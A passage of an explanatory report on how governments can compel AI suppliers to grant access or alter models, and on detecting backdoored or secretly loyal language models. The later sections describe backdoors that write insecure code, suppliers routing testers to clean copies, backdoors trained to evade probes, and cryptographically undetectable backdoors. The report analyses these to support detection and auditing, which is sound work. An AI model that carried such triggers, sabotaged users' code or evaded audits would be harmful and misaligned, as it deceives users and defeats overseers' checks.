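| Technical capability notices (UK) | Only with a separate warrant | Yes | Encryption, yes; otherwise disputed | Yes | Probably |
| Assistance and Access Act (Australia) | Only with a separate warrant | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | Yes | Yes |
| National Intelligence Law (China) | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
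| 2021 vulnerability rules (China) | Reports of flaws | No | Only to repair flaws | Partly | For ordinary software flaws |

### Section 702

PRISM operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Agencies may not use Section 702 to target Americans, but they collect Americans' messages with foreign targets and can search them later.

The law applies to an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024 this meant phone companies, email and messaging services, remote computing services, and other communication services with access to messages (old text in FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 1881*). The surveillance court ruled that one company, which *The New York Times* reported ran a data center, fell outside this definition. In April 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications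 (official text at govinfo). *Title 50, §1881* lists narrow exceptions for dwellings, community facilities, places that serve food, and public accommodations such as hotels.

The old definition almost certainly covered hosted chatbots too, because it included remote computing services, which store or process data for the public over a network. The 2024 wording matters more for the companies the AI developer relies on. An agency could now go to the owner of a data center where the developer rents space, and the developer might never find out. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case, but the law's text has no such limit.

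Read literally, the definition might even cover a developer that only publishes open weights, since it also has equipment that can carry messages. But that developer has no user conversations to hand over.

The law lapsed on June 12, 2026, the day after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. This changed little for companies, because collection can continue until the surveillance court's current yearly approval runs out on March 17, 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day. It can challenge the demand, but the court has 30 days to decide and would probably order the company to comply, according to Elizabeth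 Goitein, a privacy advocate quoted in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

Phone companies had warned that Congress could not expect them to carry the legal risk after the law expired, according to *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that he still wanted a quick renewal so that internet companies would not start refusing to cooperate. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to put the renewal in the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

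The order a company receives can demand "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition", meaning the collection of the target's communications. The company must also protect the secrecy of the operation. Such an order clearly covers handing over a foreign user's chats, but it is disputed whether "assistance" means only the help needed to copy messages or also includes writing new software and weakening a product. In 2017 officials told Senator Ron Wyden that the government had not so far asked the surveillance court to make a company alter its encryption, which did not settle whether it could.

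The same provision requires the company to help with "a minimum of interference" to the service the target receives. In 2003 a federal appeals court interpreted the same phrase in the ordinary wiretap law. The FBI had made a company that offered drivers emergency assistance open the microphone in a suspect's car so that agents could listen. The judges ruled 2–1 that this was too much interference, because the driver could not use the emergency service properly while the FBI was listening. A version that left the service working might have been lawful, since the judges did not object to turning a safety product into a listening device in itself.

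If the surveillance court has interpreted "assistance" more broadly, the public may not know. The government had until September 13 to publish or summarize the March 2026 opinion in which the court authorized another year of collection but reportedly criticized how analysts searched for Americans' messages. Two senators complained in late October that the government had still done neither.

### National security letters

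The FBI can send a national security letter without asking a judge. In terrorism and counterintelligence cases, it can use the version for communications companies to request a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records for calls. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded in 2008 that this list is complete. The FBI therefore cannot use a letter to demand the text of a conversation, and nothing in the law lets it use one to make a company build or change anything.

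An AI company may not have to answer a national security letter. The law applies to a "wire or electronic communication service provider" and doesn't mention remote computing services. A chatbot company could argue that its customers are not using it to communicate with anyone. If it lost that argument, it would mostly have to hand over information linking an account to a real person, which may be enough for an agency that wants to know who asked a question.

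The FBI can attach a secrecy order by certifying that disclosure might harm national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. Since 2015, a company that objects has been able to make the FBI go to court within 30 days to justify the order. A federal appeals court upheld this system in 2017.

### The 2016 Apple case

In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write and sign new software for a single iPhone. Its user, Syed Rizwan Farook, and his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. His employer, the county government, owned the phone and agreed to a search, but the phone was locked and might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes.

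On February 16, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone by making a special version of its operating system. This version would turn off the automatic erasure, remove the delays between passcode guesses and let a computer enter the guesses electronically. An iPhone takes about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so a computer could then try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes. The FBI needed Apple because an iPhone will run only an operating system with Apple's digital signature. The order required Apple to tie the software to that phone's unique identification number so that it would not work on any other.

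The legal basis was the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. Under that decision, a court can order a company to help only if the company has some connection to the case, the help is necessary, and the burden is not unreasonable.

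Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It objected more strongly to the precedent, since other prosecutors also wanted locked phones opened and a tool made for one phone could be adapted for others. It also argued that code is speech and that the government cannot force a company to write it. The government replied that it wanted help with one phone and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterward.

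No court decided who was right. The day before the hearing, the government asked to postpone it, and in late March it dropped the case after an outside party unlocked the phone. On February 29, a judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request about another iPhone, in a drug case. He reasoned that the All Writs Act fills gaps in the law but does not give the government powers that Congress has considered and chosen not to grant. His decision does not bind other courts. The Brooklyn request was less demanding than the one in San Bernardino, because the phone ran older software and Apple could extract its data without writing new code.

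The act isn't limited to communications companies, so it can reach any AI developer under an American court's authority. A court can use it only to support a power it already has, usually to enforce a search warrant, and a judge can seal the order to keep it secret. Whether a court can use the act to make a company write software is still disputed. An AI supplier would find it harder than Apple did to argue that an order was too burdensome, because its staff already change models, adapters and system prompts in their daily work.

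### An open order to withdraw a model

The June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used none of these surveillance laws. In a letter, the Commerce Department told the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12.

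The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking requests. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

The directive's legal basis was export control. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why lawyers doubt that basis. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

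The department eased the restrictions on Mythos for some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the rest on June 30. Anthropic had promised to address the security risks and work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to a letter described in Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

The June directive governed who could use a model and did not make Anthropic secretly alter one. War Secretary Hegseth's threat in February to use the Defense Production Act would also have led to a public order, but one about the terms of use. Still, the June directive shows how quickly a company may obey an order with a doubtful legal basis. Anthropic cut off all its customers that evening, long before any court could have considered the order.

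That same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request. None of the limits on compulsory orders apply when a company agrees to help. Other laws might apply, such as those protecting customers' privacy, but no one can enforce them without knowing about the arrangement.

### Britain's technical capability notices

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to carry out future warrants. The authorities still need a separate warrant or authorization to get a user's data. The home secretary must consult the company and consider the cost and technical feasibility. A senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, must also approve the notice.

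These notices are the clearest power in any of the four countries to make a company build access. Regulations from 2018 allow the government to require enough capacity to intercept one in every 10,000 of a service's users at once. For a chatbot with 20 million users, that would be 2,000 people. A notice can also require a company to remove encryption it applied itself, where practicable. The company needs the home secretary's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

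The law probably covers AI suppliers, because it applies to services that help people create, manage or store messages sent over a network. The government can also serve notices on companies abroad. The 2018 regulations exempt services with no more than 10,000 British users, which would exclude many small companies but none of the leading chatbots.

In 2024 Parliament also gave the home secretary the power to require a particular company to give notice before making changes that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. An AI supplier under this requirement would have to tell the government before, for example, encrypting stored chats so that its own staff could not read them. The government says this is not a veto, but it could respond with a capability notice, and the 2024 law bars the company from making such a change while that notice is under review. A review could therefore delay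 a security improvement for months, even if no one decided to forbid it.

### Apple's second fight, 2025–2026

Apple's Advanced Data Protection encrypts backups, photos and other files in iCloud with keys that only the user's devices hold, so Apple cannot read them even if a court orders it to. On February 7, 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users that month. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains that without the feature, Apple keeps the keys to those files and can respond to legal demands.

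Apple challenged the order in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. The judges refused in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), and the public learned that Apple was suing the home secretary over the power to issue technical capability notices. The government could still refuse to say whether it had issued one.

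In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had withdrawn the first notice and, in September, issued another aimed at British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's case because of a "change in circumstances", according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, but a separate case by campaign groups continued. Apple brought a new claim in July 2026.

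The government still would not say whether it held information about the notice, and in February 2026 the information commissioner, who handles disputes over freedom-of-information requests, accepted that refusal (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Britain reportedly allowed Apple to brief the US vice president and attorney general but forbade it to discuss the matter further with Congress. Two members of Congress complained about this in a letter quoted by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges who heard the next stage of the dispute.

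On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the home secretary had given Apple a notice. She had given evidence that ministers and officials never confirmed or denied it, although newspapers had repeatedly cited government sources. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that she gave no details of the investigation that supposedly failed to identify any such source. She also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had caused damage. The tribunal usually defers heavily to ministers on national security, so her loss on this point suggests that her case for secrecy was weak.

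A government spokesperson then said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies, according to Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

The public learned of the order within weeks, but official confirmation took 21 months. The order was unusually hard to hide because British customers could see that they had lost a security feature. An order to keep chat logs for longer, or to add a copying tool behind a chatbot, would have no such visible effect.

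### Australia's "systemic weakness" rule

Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018, an agency can ask a company for voluntary help, require it to use abilities it already has, or, with the approval of two ministers, require it to build new ones. The agency still needs a warrant to access someone's private data. Anyone who reveals a request or notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years.

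The law applies to anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia, and to companies that develop or update software for such services. It therefore covers suppliers of hosted AI, and probably also companies that write software for running open-weight models.

The act lists the kinds of help agencies may seek, including installing software, changing the characteristics of a service, replacing one service with another, and hiding the fact that something was done covertly. The law therefore allows a company to change a product for an agency, but the company cannot be made to put a "systemic weakness" into encryption or another form of electronic protection, or to leave one unrepaired.

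A systemic weakness is one that affects "a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness put selectively into technology connected with a particular person. However, even a selective weakness is forbidden if it creates a material risk that an unauthorized outsider could access other people's information.

Critics of the law objected that nobody knows how large a "class of technology" is. It could mean all smartphones or one version of one messaging app. Supporters can answer that the rule about other people's information matters more, and that engineers can investigate whether a tool would break it. But engineers would have to predict how the tool might be misused, which is difficult. For example, anyone who takes control of a switch meant to send one account to a different model can use it on another account. The intruders in Greece who took over Ericsson's wiretapping function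 did much the same.

### How far Chinese law compels

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request such help. Neither article lists the kinds of help or distinguishes AI companies from other organizations.

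People disagree over whether a general duty to cooperate lets an agency demand anything it wants. Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese security, argued in 2017 that the law put broad new obligations on companies and individuals. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun, writing for the equipment maker Huawei in 2018, replied that no Chinese law authorized the government to make a manufacturer plant backdoors or spyware. They could point to the words "in accordance with the law", and to Article 8, which tells the agencies to respect people's rights and interests.

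Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, found this unconvincing because a company has no independent court in which to enforce such limits. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School thinks foreign commentators have read too much into Article 7, but he also doubts that the law's wording determines whether the authorities get their way. They disagree more about the text than about the danger, and their shared point is persuasive. A foreign customer assessing a Chinese supplier learns little from the exact meaning of Article 7 if the supplier could not safely refuse anyway.

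Other laws are more specific. The 2015 counterterrorism law requires internet companies to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption in terrorism cases, which in effect means building access for the authorities. Article 28 of the intelligence law allows the authorities to detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing intelligence work, though it's unclear whether declining a request counts as obstruction.

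The 2021 rules on vulnerabilities apply automatically, without an individual order. A company that learns of a security flaw in its hardware or software must report it to the industry ministry within two days and must also repair it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a repair is available or give details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used program.

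As written, these rules help get flaws repaired. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso argued in 2023 that the rules also supply China's hackers with information about flaws, because the ministry shares reports with bodies including part of the civilian intelligence service. A state that learns of a flaw before the repair reaches customers has a short time to exploit it. But the rules do not make companies create flaws or leave them open. A flaw in the software that serves a model would clearly count as a product vulnerability, though it is uncertain whether a backdoor in the model's weights would.

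### A modified model for one user

Suppose an agency wants to read the files on one person's computer. It orders the supplier of a hosted coding assistant to switch that person's account to a modified copy of the model, which will write a hidden flaw into the person's software that lets the agency break in. Everyone else keeps the normal model. The order would require the supplier to build a means of access, change its product and tell no one.

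In the United States, the agency would probably use Section 702 if the user were a foreigner abroad. Its best argument is that the law covers information obtained "from or with the assistance of" a provider and allows it to demand all necessary assistance. It could add that the user would still have a working coding assistant, unlike the driver in the 2003 case, whose emergency service did not work properly. The best reply is that deliberately flawed code seriously interferes with a service whose whole purpose is to write good code, and that someone other than the agency might exploit the flaw. The reply seems stronger, but a secret court would hear the argument, and the user would not know to take part.

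If the person were in the United States, the agency would need a warrant and would have to rely on something like the All Writs Act for the supplier's help. It could cite the San Bernardino order, which also required Apple to provide signed software for one device. Changing one account would take less work than Apple faced. But no higher court approved that order, and the case was easier for the government because the phone's owner had consented to the search. Here, the supplier would have to deceive and attack its own customer. The supplier could also adapt Apple's argument about forced speech, since the government would be dictating what the supplier's product writes to a customer.

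British agencies could get an equipment interference warrant, which permits hacking to obtain communications or other information. A communications company that receives such a warrant must take reasonably practicable steps to help carry it out, and a capability notice could have required it to prepare the means in advance. The strongest argument for the order is that Parliament approved hacking and required companies to help with it. The supplier could respond that helping with a hack is different from making the tool used for it, and that Parliament would have said so explicitly if it had meant companies to sabotage their own products.

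Human rights law might not protect the user. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian demand that the messaging service Telegram decrypt messages, because complying would have weakened encryption for all its users. Britain is bound by the same European Convention on Human Rights, but the court's objection would not apply to a change made to only one account. The user's lawyers would have to argue that the intrusion was disproportionate in this case, or that the switching tool put other customers at risk.

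Australia has the clearest authority for the order. Its list of permitted help includes modifying and replacing a service, and its definition of a systemic weakness excludes a flaw aimed at one person. The government could also argue that the ban on systemic weaknesses covers only forms of electronic protection, such as encryption, and not a coding model. The supplier's best defense would be that the flawed code would endanger people with no connection to the investigation if the user published the program or sold it to a hospital. The agency might meet this objection by having the model copy the user's files directly instead of planting a flaw.

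In China, the agency would rely on the duty to cooperate in Article 7 and its own right to request help under Article 14. The supplier could answer that a request is not a command, that intelligence work must itself be lawful, and that no law specifically authorizes sabotaging a customer's software. This reading of the text is defensible and close to the one Huawei's lawyers gave. But the supplier would have to make this argument to the agency that made the request, and an independent judge would be unlikely to hear it.

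## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

If a supplier secretly switched one customer's coding assistant to a modified model, that customer could investigate only by giving the assistant tasks and checking the code it wrote. Testers can find more if they have the model's files, and even more if they also have a copy from before anyone tampered with it.

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test also examines the weights and the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. In a comparison, the tester looks for differences between the suspect model and a copy known to be clean.

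| Test | What the tester needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | An account | Behavior that is common or that the tester thinks to look for | Behavior with a rare or unexpected trigger |
| White-box | The model's files and hardware to run them | Odd weights, memorized poison, unusual internal activity | Backdoors unlike those the test's designers studied |
| Comparison | The files of both models | Changes made since the clean copy | A backdoor that the "clean" copy already contains |

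A supplier could also evade black-box tests of a hosted model by recognising testers' account names and sending those testers to an unmodified copy. Without proof of which version is running, a good result applies only to the copy that answered the testers.

### Why random testing fails

Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt per million. A random prompt misses it with probability 0.999999, so 100,000 independent prompts all miss it with probability 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. Testers would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

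A large developer could afford three million tests, but an agency could choose a much rarer trigger, such as a password of ten random lowercase letters, which has about 141 trillion possible values. Testers also have to recognize the hidden behaviour when it appears, and a subtle flaw in a long program is easy to overlook.

### Why most alarms can be false

Detectors that examine a model's files don't require testers to guess the trigger, but they make mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95% of compromised models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. If one in a thousand of a site's 100,000 models is compromised, the detector catches 95 of the 100 compromised models but also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 4.5% of the 2,093 flagged models are compromised.

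The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common compromised models are. If one model in ten were compromised, about 84% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Nobody knows the true rate, and it could be very different for a model that a defense ministry uses than for one that a hobbyist uploads.

Running a second, equally accurate detector on the flagged models would raise the share of correct alarms from 4.5% to about 69%, but only if the two detectors made unrelated mistakes. Reconstructing the suspected trigger is a better check, because the tester can then enter it and see what the model does.

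### The TrojAI program

The largest public effort to build such detectors was TrojAI, a program of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its final results. The program ran contests that began with image classifiers in 2020 and had reached large language models by 2024. For each contest, the US standards institute NIST prepared clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen.

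The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams had many known clean and backdoored examples to learn from. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion starts from a suspected bad output and searches for an input that produces it. It takes much more computing power, but it was arguably the more successful approach as models grew.

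The contests scored detectors by ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

In a 2024 language model contest, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1. However, every backdoor in that contest had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier contest with question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the drop is worrying because even an unreliable backdoor can be useful to a spy.

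The detectors were also sensitive to details of how NIST had trained the models, such as how strongly each example changed the weights. This suggests the teams had partly tuned their detectors to each contest. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. Even after finding a backdoor, nobody could remove it and be sure the model was clean.

### Finding a trigger without a clean copy

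*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which does not require knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behavior. It relies on models' tendency to memorize some of their training text. In the researchers' tests, backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, so the model writes a message of its own. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens and collects strings that keep recurring. It then puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts. If the string is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answers become more predictable and differ from its usual ones.

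The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had backdoors producing a fixed response, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The result is promising, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

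The scanner did less well on backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the output varies. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models with these backdoors. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with at most 14 billion weights.

The method also works less well when the trigger is a topic or an attitude rather than a particular string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. When the researchers had the model write 512 short texts from scratch, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad behavior to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

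In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested what an auditor could do with a model's weights and a specific behaviour to look for, such as no longer refusing harmful requests, but without the training data or a clean copy of the model. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. A simple search worked best. It tried about 24,000 tokens, plus the planted trigger, on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective.

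The researchers made this search much easier by including the trigger in the list of candidates and inserting each candidate where the trigger belonged. An auditor could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs, and longer phrases are too numerous to test.

Three searches were more sophisticated and adjusted the input step by step to provoke the bad behavior. They found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's refusals, but never the trigger. TrojAI had more success with this kind of search, probably because the backdoors in its main language model contest produced fixed responses that few other inputs would cause. Many inputs, by contrast, can make a chatbot answer a harmful question. The failed searches still gave a useful warning, because somebody may have tampered with a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak.

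### Watching a model while it works

An organization that runs a model can also wait for the trigger to arrive and try to detect the hidden behavior with a probe, a simple formula that combines the numbers in the model's internal activity into one score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that probes detected triggered behavior in a sleeper agent with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, although the researchers had built them without using the trigger or examples of the harmful behavior.

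In TrojAI's tests, probes averaged 0.998 when the planted response came right after the trigger during training, and 0.865 when it could come at any later point. The task was easier because the evaluators built these probes from examples that contained the trigger.

A probe does not need to be exposed to the trigger in advance, because the intended victim's prompts will eventually contain it. But only whoever runs the model can install a probe. An agency that knows which probe its target uses might also train a backdoor to evade it.

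### Comparison with a clean copy

Comparing a model with its original can reveal backdoors added by fine-tuning, as well as small edits like those Lazarus makes. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared a clean model of about 4 billion weights with backdoored versions of it. Their best method finds the main ways the weights have changed and translates these into lists of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list. In 11 of 12 tests, a word that described the backdoor was among the first ten. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, while a real tester would have to recognize it.

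Every method tested failed on at least one backdoor. Backdoors trained to leave ordinary answers unchanged often escaped comparisons of the two models' outputs or activity, but not the best comparison of their weights. Other disguises hid backdoors from the weight comparison but not from comparisons of outputs or activity. A careful tester would therefore use several methods together.

The study also shows that a comparison can mislead. The researchers trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as highly in a control as in a backdoored model. The method had found something the model learned to recognise during training, which is not by itself evidence of a backdoor.

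A clean copy of the model may not exist. Anyone can download the public model that a company built its product on, but that model might already contain a backdoor. If poisoned text entered the original training run, even the developer may not have a clean copy.

### Audits of secretly loyal models

A secret loyalty is harder to test for than a backdoor with a fixed response, because answers that serve the loyalty can be worded in many ways. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger audited their three models, which encouraged extreme action when it would help one politician. They varied how much the auditor knew and used five black-box methods, including asking direct questions and having the model complete answers that the auditor had begun. For each method, they collected 30 answers from each model at each level of knowledge.

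| What the auditor knew | Answers that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0% |
| The above, and when the loyalty activates | 0% |
| It may be a secret loyalty, and which politician it favors | 0–17%, depending on the model and method |

Knowing whom the model served helped the auditors more than knowing when it would act. The best result, five answers out of 30 (17%), came from asking the middle-sized model direct questions about the politician.

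Auditors who knew both facts could look for the behavior directly. An automated auditor that did so held 20 conversations with each of the three models and elicited the behavior in 40%, 50% and 40% of them. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations even before the researchers had trained it to be loyal, so an auditor who saw only those answers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it had already been trained that way.

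Substituting other politicians gave a fairer test. With both facts known, the five original methods exposed apparent loyalty in 18% of the middle-sized model's answers about the real beneficiary, compared with 4–8% for each of four alternatives. This comparison can confirm a suspected loyalty, but it is a slow way to find an unsuspected one. For example, testing 100 possible beneficiaries in 1,000 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take two million conversations.

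The samples were small, and the loyalty was less reliable in the automated audits than in the researchers' own tests, which made it harder to find. The researchers also did not try any white-box methods, which might do better. Still, the results suggest that audits work better when they start from a list of plausible beneficiaries than when they ask generally whether a model is hiding something.

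Checking the training data was more effective than questioning the model. The researchers gave another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and asked it to rate how worrying each conversation was. When 12.5% of the set was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned examples. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was. Even one such example would give a developer a reason to investigate, although this check might miss more carefully disguised data.

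### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impractical for anyone to detect. Their results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into groups, such as loan applications into approvals and rejections.

The first result covers testers who can only try inputs and see outputs. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. The attacker adds a signature check to a classifier. If one part of an input is a valid digital signature of the rest, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Without the secret signing key, a tester has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. Having the model's files does not help the tester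 find such an input, but it might reveal the signature check. This is a NOBUS backdoor, and seeing existing triggers does not help anyone make a new one.

The second result is stronger but covers only certain simple networks. In the main example, each neuron has a list of random numbers, g, and a random offset, b. For an input x, the neuron calculates

cos(2π(g·x + b))

Training does not change g or b. It only sets how much each neuron contributes to a total, and the answer depends on whether that total is positive or negative.

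The attacker picks values of g that look random but have a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to the input changes every g·x by a whole number plus about ½. The whole number has no effect on the cosine, but since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), the ½ changes the sign of every neuron's output, and so of the answer. The proof shows that if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from one without the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data. Some post-quantum cryptography relies on similar assumptions. As in Dual_EC, the attacker only has to choose numbers that are supposed to be random. But anyone who sees an input both before and after the attacker alters it can work out the key and use it.

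These results prove that undetectable backdoors exist for some models. A particular backdoor in a language model may still be detectable, just as Crypto AG's ciphers were weak even though strong ciphers exist. The second proof also requires neurons whose random weights stay fixed, whereas developers of language models adjust nearly all the weights during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

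The attacker also needs control over the model or its random numbers, which someone who only plants text on the web doesn't have. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that attackers cannot get this kind of cryptographic protection if the secret rule for recognizing triggers enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it through the same training.

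Kaneko tested this on four models with 7–9 billion weights. When the secret rule depended on one position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than guessing.

This is only partly reassuring, because the defender must first obtain examples of triggers. Kaneko's proof also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. Researchers showed in 2024 how to build cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network used for language models. An agency with access to the stored weights could therefore hide a trigger better than one that poisons training data.

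Testers can find many backdoors in practice, but they cannot guarantee that a model has none. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

### Who put it there?

Finding a backdoor does not show who placed it or whether anyone meant to. TrojAI's researchers found that clean models can develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if someone had planted it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a developer might also include someone else's poisoned data by accident. For example, it remains uncertain why DeepSeek-R1 produced insecure code for groups that Beijing opposes.

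The trigger can provide some evidence of intent. An accident could link a political topic to bad code, but it is very unlikely to link a random password to a working command that downloads a program. Even a deliberate trigger may be harmless. Some developers insert secret triggers as fingerprints so that they can recognize copies of their model. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss these fingerprints.

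Identifying who planted a backdoor is harder still. A backdoor that favors China might come from the Chinese government, an employee who sympathizes with it, or someone who wants to discredit a Chinese company. The language a trigger is written in is poor evidence because an attacker can choose any language. An address to which the model sends stolen files is more useful, but attackers often work through other people's servers.

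Investigators would usually learn more about the source of a hidden behaviour from records than from the model. They could compare saved copies from different stages of training to find when the behaviour first appeared, then check access logs to see who changed the weights or data at that time. If the poisoned data came from a public web page, they might trace it only to an anonymous account, as happened with Jia Tan in the XZ Utils case. A developer without these records may be able to prove that its model has a backdoor but not learn how it got there.

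### Who can test models that governments use?

The developer is best placed to run these tests because it has the weights, the earlier versions and the training data. But a suspicious customer has most reason to doubt the developer, since it may be under a secrecy order. An insider who planted a backdoor might also know how the company tests for one.

A government that runs a model on its own network could also use white-box tests, if its contract allows it to examine the weights. The Pentagon's reviewers already test each new version of Claude with realistic prompts, and adding probes and trigger searches would give more protection. The government would still lack the training data, and comparing a new version with old ones would help only a little because retraining changes so much of a model.

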